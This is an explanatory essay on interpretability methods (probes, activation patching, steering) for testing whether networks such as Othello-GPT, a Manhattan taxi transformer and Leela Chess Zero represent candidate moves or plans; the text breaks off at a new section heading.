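# How to tell whether a neural network's activations represent distinct candidate actions or plans

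## Candidates, activations and the tools for reading them

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. When the output is an action, such as a chess move, a push on a box or the next word of a sentence, some of the activations may represent candidates. A candidate is any action or plan that the network could select, whether or not it does. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, have claimed that several networks' activations contain candidates before the network selects one. It is hard to tell from the output alone whether they are right.

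*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White has one winning move, knight to g6. Black can only take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with the rook on h4. At least three different processes could lead a network to play knight to g6, so the move alone doesn't show which one the network used. Training may have included this position, or a very similar one, and stored the answer in the network's weights (the fixed numbers that training sets). The network may instead apply a local rule, perhaps one that favours knight moves onto squares near an exposed king, without computing what happens afterwards. Or its activations may represent both the knight move and another move, with an estimate of how good each is, and the network plays the move with the higher estimate.

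Testing a network on positions unlike any in training can expose pure lookup, which fails on them, but it does much less to distinguish comparing candidates from applying a large stock of good rules. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example of this difficulty, using a recurrent network of four noisy units, in which signals loop back, and a chain in which they only run forward. At a fixed response delay, the two systems have identical input-output behaviour, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording from one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. The example comes from a dispute about consciousness, but the need to look inside the network applies to planning too.

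### Search, and doubts about looking for it

Much of the interest in candidates comes from the idea that a network might learn to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the paper behind much of this discussion, defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system itself represents. The definition concerns internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle well, because it runs no search.

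In *Searching for Search*, an Alignment Forum post, NicholasKees and janus (2022) write that the standard examples of search all generate candidate solutions, evaluate them, and use the evaluations to narrow the field. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes this kind of process, selection, from control. A selection process can construct many options, get feedback on each and output one, whereas a control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes exactly one path and corrects it along the way.

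On the generate-and-evaluate account, internal search requires at least two candidates to appear in the activations, together or one after the other, because otherwise there is nothing to select between. A network whose activations contain only the line of play it goes on to follow may well be looking ahead, but that is not evidence that it compared alternatives.

Safety researchers care about more than how many candidates a network represents. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about work in progress, Garriga-Alonso (2023) hypothesized that a network contains candidate plans and evaluations of how well each serves the network's objectives, and that probes could detect them. The evaluations would be a clue to what the network is planning for. He considers planning the most likely source of existential risk from AI without human intervention, and said there was very little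 empirical work on it.

There are good reasons to doubt the programme, some of them from people who were drawn to it. *Searching for Searching for Search* attempts a definition broad enough to cover every process that deserves to be called search, but concludes that the definition is useless because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network. Its examples show why. "Babble and prune" generates random options and keeps the best, gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search starts with the whole space and discards half at every step. Only babble and prune would leave anything like a list of separate candidates. NicholasKees and janus add that a search need not run over solutions. A chess player can search over threats, since every good plan must deal with them, and a network that did the same would contain threats rather than the moves a researcher was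 looking for.

It is also unclear whether training would produce search. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, performs a fixed number of steps in one pass and does not reuse its weights from layer to layer, so a model whose search needed an evaluation routine five times in sequence would have to learn that routine five times. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* makes an exception for domains with few exploitable regularities, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut is more efficient than searching. Puzzles and games are therefore a reasonable place to look first, though a positive finding there may not apply to a model of ordinary text.

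These objections apply most strongly to attempts to recognise a complete search algorithm. *Searching for Searching for Search* itself suggests looking instead for representations of the options under consideration, or for single steps such as evaluation, without deciding beforehand which algorithm they belong to. Even then, as NicholasKees and janus point out, a test for candidates can in practice find only those in a format the method can detect, so a negative result is weak evidence that there are none.

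### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Llama needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token's place in the sequence is called its token position. Token positions can also represent things other than text. In the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, each of the 64 squares is a token position.

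The network assigns each position a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a position after a given layer is the activation at that position and layer. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It adds to it, and the running vector to which every layer adds is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step in a form that amounts to this:

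new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 10 is therefore the starting vector plus everything the ten layers have added. (The equation omits a rescaling step, which complicates this slightly.) Because the contributions form a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one of them and then run the rest of the computation.

Of the two added terms, attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give to the others, then brings over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. The chess network has 360 heads in 15 layers. In a language model a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, whereas in the chess network any square can draw on any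 other. After the last layer, the network converts the final vectors into one score, or logit, for each possible output, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

A single number in an activation vector seldom has a clear meaning, since it tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, usually ones that are directions in the space of possible vectors. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, with the direction (1, 0) standing for knight to g6 and (0, 1) for rook to h4. The vector (3, 2) would then contain the knight move at strength 3 and the rook move at strength 2, and anyone who knew the directions could read or change either one. Real vectors are far longer, but a network may still represent more features than its vectors have numbers. The directions must then overlap, which is called superposition, and changing one feature disturbs others.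 Barez and colleagues consider the idea that features are directions a useful approximation with known counterexamples, and they consider superposition in large models an unproven hypothesis.

### Probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. They run the network on many labelled inputs, save the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from them, without changing the network. A linear probe mainly learns a direction for each label and measures how far the activation vector extends along it. If the probe predicts well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the property can be read from those activations.

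A successful probe shows only that information about a property can be decoded from the activations. Later layers may not use that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also be detecting a correlate of the property. NicholasKees and janus mention probes that predict "king safety" from inside AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and note that these might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the property is absent, because the activations may encode it in a form that this kind of probe cannot extract.

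A probe can also score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading information already encoded in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes of the same design to predict those tags. ELMo cannot have encoded the random tags, so a probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a gap of 26.0 points, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a gap of 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about what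 ELMo encodes, since a probe of that design does nearly as well on random tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this construction because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same control tag. The paper argues that the control therefore rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles a linguistic task. Later work has adapted the control to the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to separate two groups of internal states, one of which was more common early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers beat it. Random tags don't guard against the main shortcut for candidates,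 reconstruction, in which the probe works out an alternative from the prompt or from the choice.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information and watching the output. The crudest method, ablation, sets a component's contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output gets worse, the component mattered, but the result doesn't show what it mattered for. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations carry the information that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation can worsen the output by disrupting any of these.

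Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and lets the computation continue. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a change in the output is due to the landmark.

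In an invented example, the model gives "Rome" a logit of 5 and "Paris" a logit of 2 on the Colosseum prompt. The difference, 3, is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two answers, or log-odds. The odds are therefore about 20 to 1 in favour of "Rome", a probability of 95 per cent if only these two answers are counted. On the Eiffel Tower prompt the logits are 1 and 5, a difference of −4. After the patch, the Colosseum prompt yields 3 and 4, a difference of −1, and the probability of "Rome" falls to 27 per cent. The patch has moved the log-odds by 4 of the 7 units that separate the two unpatched runs, or 57 per cent of the way.

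Researchers prefer log-odds to probabilities because a network's components add to its logits, and the same addition can change a probability a lot or very little. Jenner and colleagues found that patching one particular square in a middle layer of the chess network lowered the log-odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size would take a move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent, but would take a move at 99 per cent only to about 94 per cent.

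What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that feed a third. If the third requires both, restoring either one alone does nothing, but damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If either is enough, damaging one alone has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Something similar happens in real transformers, where backup heads take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study they cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. A null result from a single patch is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is absent.

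Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a chosen direction while the network runs. The direction may come from a probe or from the average difference between activations in two kinds of case. If the output shifts as predicted, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues warn that steering may alter several features at once or work through an unintended pathway, so success does not show that the network ordinarily reaches its outputs that way. A related method, amnesic probing, erases the direction that a probe has found and measures what the network can no longer do. This tests fairly directly whether the network uses the information the probe reads, although a redundant copy of that information elsewhere in the network can hide the effect.

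In practice, a probe can read information from a model's activations that the model does not use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested language models from three families on rhyming couplets. In all three, a linear probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Patching at that point had a substantial effect in only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-27B. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning to require that a feature both encode a future word and influence the output well before that word is due.

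An activation could pass both tests without representing a candidate action. Suppose that a probe reads "rook to h4" from the activation on square h4 in the chess puzzle, and that patching this activation makes the knight move less likely. The activation could hold the rook move as part of a plan, but it could equally hold the fact that a rook on h4 would attack the king, which is true of the board whether or not the network represents anyone moving there. The information would be readable and used in both cases, so a claim about candidates needs further conditions.

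## Othello boards and city maps: facts from which options can be read

The ambiguity of the rook on h4 appears on a larger scale in two networks, one that continues games of Othello and one that picks turns for a taxi in Manhattan. Researchers can read nearly every available option from the networks' activations, but there is no good evidence that either network represented an option as something to choose or reject.

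### The board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal play. The network receives only the list of squares played so far, without the rules or the board, and has to predict the next one. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, since a version trained without any game that opens on C5, a quarter of the game tree, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

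Because the moves in Othello-GPT's training games were chosen at random, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. With eight legal moves, each should get one eighth. Training never rewards the network for ranking one legal move above another. If someone wants a single move, a program outside the network draws it from the probabilities.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the gap in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The direction that represents black on one turn therefore represents white on the next,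 so a single linear probe for black can't work on every turn. A linear probe trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the finding about board representations to seven language models.

Both groups also tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output changed for one square, say from white to black on E6, and let the network finish computing. They compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, and counted every square wrongly included or left out as an error. The network made 0.12 errors per position with the edit, against 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). Nanda and colleagues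 got the same effect with a simpler method, adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer (0.10 errors against 2.72).

So the network's predictions depend on the encoded board, and the legal moves follow from the board and the rules. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the set of legal next moves as a property of the game state. These edits don't isolate a part of the activations that is specific to one move. The 2.68 errors without an edit help explain why. One disc can lie on several lines, so changing it alters the list of legal moves in two or three places.

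The network does not always work out the board before the moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were right. To find the predicted moves at each layer, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into logits as if it were the last layer. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right before the board was, and this became more common towards the end. Simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

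In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied moves directly, using linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves. This is closer to a representation of actions, but legality is still a property of the position, and Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, where the network has to predict which legal move an expert would prefer. For each square, they measured how much the probability of the predicted move fell when they changed the network's encoding of the disc there. In the network trained on random play, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, but in the championship network many other squares mattered too. A move's quality depends on more of the board than its legality does, so we would expect this result whether the network compares moves or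 applies rules of thumb to the whole position.

### Eight probes in a taxi network

The taxi network looks like a much stronger case. Vafa and colleagues trained it in 2024 on random walks through Manhattan. Given a ride's origin, destination and turns so far, such as N or SW, the network predicts the next turn. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), who call it TaxiGPT in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the activations from rides that had reached each of 4,516 intersections. They subtracted the overall average from each of these, which gave one direction per intersection. At layer 18 of 48, they could tell where the taxi was with 99.7 per cent accuracy by finding the nearest average.

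These directions affect which turn the network chooses next. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination. The researchers removed the direction for its actual intersection and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the destination but required a different turn. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93.0 per cent of 200 scenes, compared with 8.0 per cent when the edit used random intersections.

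The result that most resembles a set of candidates comes from eight linear probes, one for each compass move. Given an activation from an ordinary ride, the probe for east predicts the direction of the intersection that the taxi would reach by going east. The probe's answer is the intersection whose direction, out of 4,516, lies closest to its output. The researchers trained the probes on 4,000 rides, leaving out all activations from a quarter of the intersections, and tested them at those intersections on 4,000 other rides. Across 113,998 combinations of an activation and a legal move, the probes found the right intersection 89.2 per cent of the time. These combinations include moves that the taxi didn't make, so if it goes north from a corner with streets to the north and east, the probe for east can still find the intersection it would have reached by going east.

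Perhaps the network represents the outcome of every available move before it selects one. But it may represent only where the taxi is, while the probe supplies the rest. Information theory shows why this second possibility is hard to exclude. Let H(A | B) be the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B. On a fixed map, the current intersection and the move determine the next intersection, so

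H(next intersection after going east | current intersection) = 0

An activation that identifies the taxi's exact position therefore carries full information about where every legal move would lead, even if the network never computes any of those outcomes.

Information can be present in a form that a linear probe can't extract, and testing on held-out intersections prevents a probe from memorising individual streets. But a probe could still learn a general rule. Beckmann and colleagues found that the intersection directions encode latitude and longitude almost linearly, with an R² of 0.988 on held-out intersections, where 1 would be perfect. The probe for east might therefore reconstruct the answer by doing little more than shifting the encoded location eastwards, and the search for the closest intersection would then find it. Beckmann and colleagues also ran a control with shuffled targets,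 on which the probes scored 0.03 per cent, about what blind guessing among 4,516 intersections would give. This control doesn't rule out reconstruction, because shuffled targets contain no rule to learn.

How well a network represents the taxi's position probably does not fully explain the street probes' scores. Two smaller versions of the network identified the taxi's intersection about equally well, but the street probes scored 94.8 per cent on the one that had also learned to predict its own next internal state and 81.9 per cent on the other. Training can evidently make the results of moves easier to read. The network might store each result separately, or it might arrange the intersections so that every move corresponds to a simple shift. The probe scores are consistent with both explanations. It would help to run the eight probes on the average vector for each intersection. If they did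 just as well with the route and destination averaged out, the outcomes would be readable from the network's representation of position alone.

In a steering test, Beckmann and colleagues gave the network a prompt with its ordinary contents averaged out, added the direction for a chosen intersection and then supplied a move. They recorded which intersection's direction grew most at the move's token position. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. This is better evidence than the probes that the network has learned the street connections, because no trained probe computes the step from one intersection to the next. But the move is already in the input when the new intersection appears, so the test shows that the network updates the taxi's position after a turn, not whether it represents where a turn would lead before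 making it.

Both results are best understood as evidence of a map, which is how Beckmann and colleagues present them. Their explanation of how TaxiGPT picks a turn also doesn't require the network to compare outcomes. The direction for the current intersection gives legal moves logits of about 12, against −4 for illegal ones. A separate "goal compass" encodes the bearing of the destination and raises the logits of moves that point towards it. When the researchers removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of moves stayed legal, but on trips of 18 to 32 moves the taxi reached its destination 23 per cent of the time instead of 94. A driver who knows which streets are open and which way the destination lies can choose a sensible turn without working out where any turn leads, which in Demski's terms would be control rather than selection.

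### What the criteria for representation leave open

By the usual philosophical standards the taxi's position is a genuine representation, so those standards can't identify candidates unaided. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property, and a test for each:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. A successful probe shows this.
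2. Use: the system uses that information for its task. Reducing the information, while leaving information about other properties alone, should make the output worse.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong. Correcting them, again with other properties left alone, should then improve the output.

For theories that treat representing as carrying information, a good probe already provides substantial evidence of representation, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT as its case study. TaxiGPT's position code also does well on the other criteria. The teleportation edits are good evidence that the network uses the code. The code can also misrepresent the taxi's position. On long rides, the direction for a wrong intersection sometimes becomes the strongest, and the network then picks a turn that is illegal at the taxi's actual location. Reinforcing the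 correct direction after every move raised the share of long rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Together, these findings establish that the network represents a location.

Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for different theories, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) sets out one such theory, "varitel semantics". Roughly, a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or selection has stabilised. For TaxiGPT, this favours saying that the activations represent position and bearing, which already explain most of the turns. To show that they also represent candidate actions, one would need to find behaviour that position and bearing don't explain.

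Philosophers have mostly developed these ideas for states that inform a system about the world. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends four similar conditions for such states only, but allows that there may be others whose function is to bring something about. Ward (2026) argues that the usual focus on descriptive states is inadequate for the mind and brain sciences, which also attribute states such as motor commands to the brain. A candidate action differs somewhat from both a description and a command. A motor command fails if the movement does not happen, whereas an unchosen candidate may have worked well and lost to a better one. A candidate can still misrepresent by including the wrong consequences. If a chess network favours a capture because its activations omit the recapture, adding the recapture should make the network favour the move less.

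### Four working conditions

Othello-GPT and TaxiGPT suggest what a candidate would need in addition. Part of a network's activations represents a candidate if:

1. its content concerns an action and what follows from it;
2. it is separable from its rivals, so that an experimenter can change it and leave their representations as they were;
3. it competes with them for control of the output;
4. it changes when that option changes and the rest of the situation does not.

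This is a working list for judging experiments, not a standard definition from philosophy or interpretability.

The requirement about consequences excludes logits. Each of TaxiGPT's eight move logits corresponds to one action and competes with the others, but the logit for "east" doesn't encode where moving east leads. Without this requirement, every network with a list of possible outputs would count as representing candidate actions.

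Separability is based on Harding's requirement that an edit leave other properties alone, meaning that probes for those properties give almost the same predictions as before. Perfect isolation is unrealistic when directions overlap, so Harding suggests comparing an edit's side effects with those of random edits of the same size. In Leela, the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the relevant moves belong to different board squares, but two directions within a single vector could also be separable. The taxi's position does not meet this criterion, because changing it changes the outcome of every available move at once.

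A test for competition applies Harding's use criterion to candidates that rival each other. Strengthening one candidate should make another less likely, and removing the favourite should make a rival the most likely output. But probabilities always sum to one, so raising one output's probability lowers the rest whatever the mechanism. A convincing test would therefore also show that the network represented the rival on the same input.

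The condition about selective change is meant to catch probes that reconstruct the unchosen option from the chosen one. If a network chooses between two routes and an experimenter blocks a street on the one it doesn't take, the representation of that route should change and the other should stay the same. A probe that infers the unchosen route from the choice will miss the change, because the choice is the same, but a probe that picks up the blocked street from the prompt will still detect it. Experimenters can't run this test through TaxiGPT's input, because its streets never change. They can run it on a network that receives its map in the prompt, and an experiment on the language model Gemma uses pairs of worlds that differ only in an unchosen route.

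None of these conditions is enough alone. A feature for "the bridge is closed" changes with one route and shifts the output, and an experimenter may be able to edit it by itself, but it still represents a fact about the bridge rather than a candidate route. A network that fails the tests could still represent candidates, since it might compare options that it represents one after another or in a code that mixes them together.

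### A square that can be captured

Features like "this square can be captured" are the hardest to classify because they describe the position and also seem to recommend a move. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called representations that do both "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

Othello-GPT contains features of roughly this kind. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) searched the network's MLPs for neurons that detect the patterns of discs which make a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, between 15 and 18 for each square. They found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that all make the same square playable. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding square by 1.5 per cent on average and changed the other squares by only 0.03 per cent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based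 Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits decision trees to the neurons, using only the contents of squares, the latest move and the discs it turned over.

These neurons do well on separability. They should also switch off when a change to the board makes their move illegal, although the same change will often affect other moves. It is less clear that they represent the content of a move. If a neuron responds alike to several lines that end at G1, it indicates that G1 is playable but not which discs the move would flip. There is also no real competition between moves, because the training task gives every legal move equal probability. Ablating pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of their square by 15 per cent on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this evens out the probabilities. On the working list, the pattern neurons are therefore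 state features that happen to concern moves.

A fair objection is that "G1 is legal" and "play G1" always coincide in this network, since it learned to predict exactly the legal moves. Harding accepts that when two properties go together in the training data and no edit can separate them, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent. Cao and colleagues' probes help a little to distinguish the two, because they can also pick out illegal moves that would be legal if it were the opponent's turn. The current player can't make those moves, so information about them can hardly mean "play this move".

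A probe's label can mislead here too. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for discs that the latest move had captured. Subtracting it shifted the network's predictions towards those for a board without that capture (0.486 errors, against 1.686 without the subtraction). A probe for "captured" would find this direction, and an edit would confirm that it affects the predictions, but it represents a capture that has already happened rather than a candidate move.

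Chess makes it easier to distinguish a feature for the fact that a piece can be captured from one for the capture as a candidate move, because many legal captures are bad. Suppose a white bishop can capture a black knight, and an experimenter changes only whether Black can recapture. A feature for the fact alone should not change, while a candidate that includes the consequences should. The experimenter could also strengthen the feature and see which moves become more likely. If it represents the capture as a candidate move, the capture should become more likely whenever it is legal. If it represents only the fact, the effect should depend on whose turn it is, and with Black to move, defending the knight or moving it away should become more likely.

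## Chess: two candidate moves tied to different board squares

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a better place than Othello-GPT to look for candidate moves, because its training rewards good moves and many legal chess moves are bad. Its design also suggests where in the activations a particular move might be represented.

Leela is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. In competition, it combines a neural network with a search program that explores many continuations. The experiments use the network alone, which takes one position and computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass. A bot that uses a slightly smaller network of this kind, without search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Without a search program, any comparison between moves must happen within the network's layers.

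### How a square comes to stand for a move

Each of the 64 squares has its own vector of 768 numbers. At first, the vector records little more than which piece stands on the square and where the square is. Attention then adds information from other squares, layer by layer. After the last layer, two small networks turn each square's vector into a source vector s, for moves that start there, and a target vector t, for moves that end there. The logit for moving a piece from square i to square j is

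logit(i → j) = sᵢ · tⱼ

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This gives a 64 × 64 table with one entry for each pair of squares. The program discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining logits into probabilities. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the same scheme for newer Leela networks. Pawn promotions need some extra machinery.

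The logit for knight to g6 therefore depends only on the final vectors at g6 and at the square the knight comes from. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores moves it might make later in the game at the squares those moves involve. The architecture doesn't require this, since attention could put information about a future rook move on any square.

### Looking ahead along one line

In these studies, a "move" is one turn by one player. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, the first move is White's knight to g6, the second is Black's capture, and the third is White's rook to h4. The second and third moves haven't happened when Leela receives the position.

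Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would get wrong, so they compared Leela, which has 109 million parameters, with a much weaker network of 390,000. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10 per cent, Leela gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

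Patching also required a corrupted board for each puzzle, which is a nearly identical position where the winning move no longer works. A program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. It kept changes that pushed Leela's probability for the original move below 10 per cent but lowered the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. These changes therefore matter for reasons that the weak network fails to detect.

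The researchers then copied activations from the corrupted board into the run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In early layers, the altered square mattered most, which is inevitable because the two boards differ only there. In late layers, the first move's target square mattered most, which also follows from the architecture. In the layers between, the third move's target square mattered most. Patching that square in layer 10 produced the 1.88 drop in log-odds mentioned earlier. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

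Attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) accounts for part of the shift from the third move's square to the first's. When it updates the first move's square, it often attends to the third's. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 attention weights together had a much smaller effect.

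Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's square, except back to the square where the piece started. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. This is the study's best evidence that Leela's activations include information about what a future move would lead to. Activations need to include this to represent a candidate move rather than just a logit.

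Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It takes the activation at the first move's square and scores every square as the possible target. After layer 12 it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights. Training therefore made the move much easier to decode, but Leela may not have already computed it. A trained network also computes threats, pins and attacked squares, and the probe might assemble the move from those. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harmed Leela's play, but so did random changes of similar size. He had no result in which adding a direction made Leela switch to a specific different move.

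All of this concerns a single line, the one Leela goes on to play. Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

### Two lines at roughly even odds

Cruz (2025) studied that question in the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz labels each puzzle by the squares its moves land on, numbering the squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. A puzzle whose three moves all land on different squares is a 123.

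With two lines the label has six digits, three for each line. An invented position, much simpler than the real puzzles, shows what 123425 means. White has a king on b2, a knight on d5 and a pawn on h6. Black has a king on g8, rooks on c8 and g4, a knight on f8 and pawns on f7 and h7. White can win a rook in two ways:

- Line A: knight to e7, check; king to h8; knight takes the rook on c8.
- Line B: knight to f6, check; king to h8; knight takes the rook on g4.

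Squares are numbered in the order they first appear. Line A uses e7, h8 and c8, so it is 123. Line B uses f6, h8 and g4, so it is 425. The king goes to h8 in both lines, but White's four moves all land on different squares. Cruz calls these four squares 1A, 3A, 1B and 3B, after the move number and the line, and patches them one at a time.

Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met Cruz's criteria. Leela had to assign each of the two first moves a probability of at least 0.3. After either move, it had to assign at least 0.7 to the expected reply, and then at least 0.7 to the expected third move. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's actual solution. Cruz also required four distinct squares for the player's moves and excluded checkmates, because Leela seems to handle them differently.

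The corrupted boards had to keep both first moves legal but make them much less attractive. In the invented position, moving the black king from g8 to h8 would do this, because neither knight move would then give check and Black could use the next turn to save the attacked rook.

Patching 1A or 1B consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move, and patching 3A or 3B often did too. In the example, degrading the activation at g4, where the knight would land two turns later, would make Leela more likely to start with knight to e7. The effects were smaller than in the single-line puzzles. Cruz attributes this mainly to the probability being split between two moves.

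The results for 1A and 1B are close to inevitable, because probabilities sum to one and Leela computes the logit for knight to f6 partly from the vector at f6. For example, if the two knight moves each have a probability of 45 per cent and all other moves share the remaining 10, a patch that only lowers the logit for knight to f6 by 1 raises the probability of knight to e7 to 63 per cent and its log-odds by 0.73.

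The results for 3A and 3B are more informative. Leela doesn't compute either first move's logit directly from g4, so a patch there can affect those logits only through other squares. Each patch also brings in activations from a board on which both lines are bad. If g4 held general information about the position, such as whether knight checks work at all, the patch should hurt both first moves. Instead, the odds of the other line tend to go up, which suggests that the information at g4 is mainly about line B. This is some evidence of separability. Raw logits would make it stronger because they would show whether e7's logit stayed the same while f6's fell, whereas odds combine the two.

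Cruz also tested which squares L12H12 connects when there are two lines by removing single attention weights. The head carried information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B, but little between the lines. In the example, it would connect c8 with e7 and g4 with f6, but not c8 with f6. If that is right, Leela processes the two lines in parallel, using the same head in the same way for each.

This result is less secure for the 123425 puzzles than for others. Jenner and colleagues had already split their puzzles by whether the opponent's reply lands on the first move's square, as it does when a sacrificed piece is captured. When the reply landed elsewhere, their effects were generally weaker, and the single L12H12 weight mattered less than all the head's other weights combined. The reply lands elsewhere in both lines of a 123425 puzzle. The lines also weren't separate in positions where two different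 first moves both force mate in two. Cruz composed these positions by hand because none turned up on Lichess. In them, L12H12 linked the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other.

### From an important square to a candidate move

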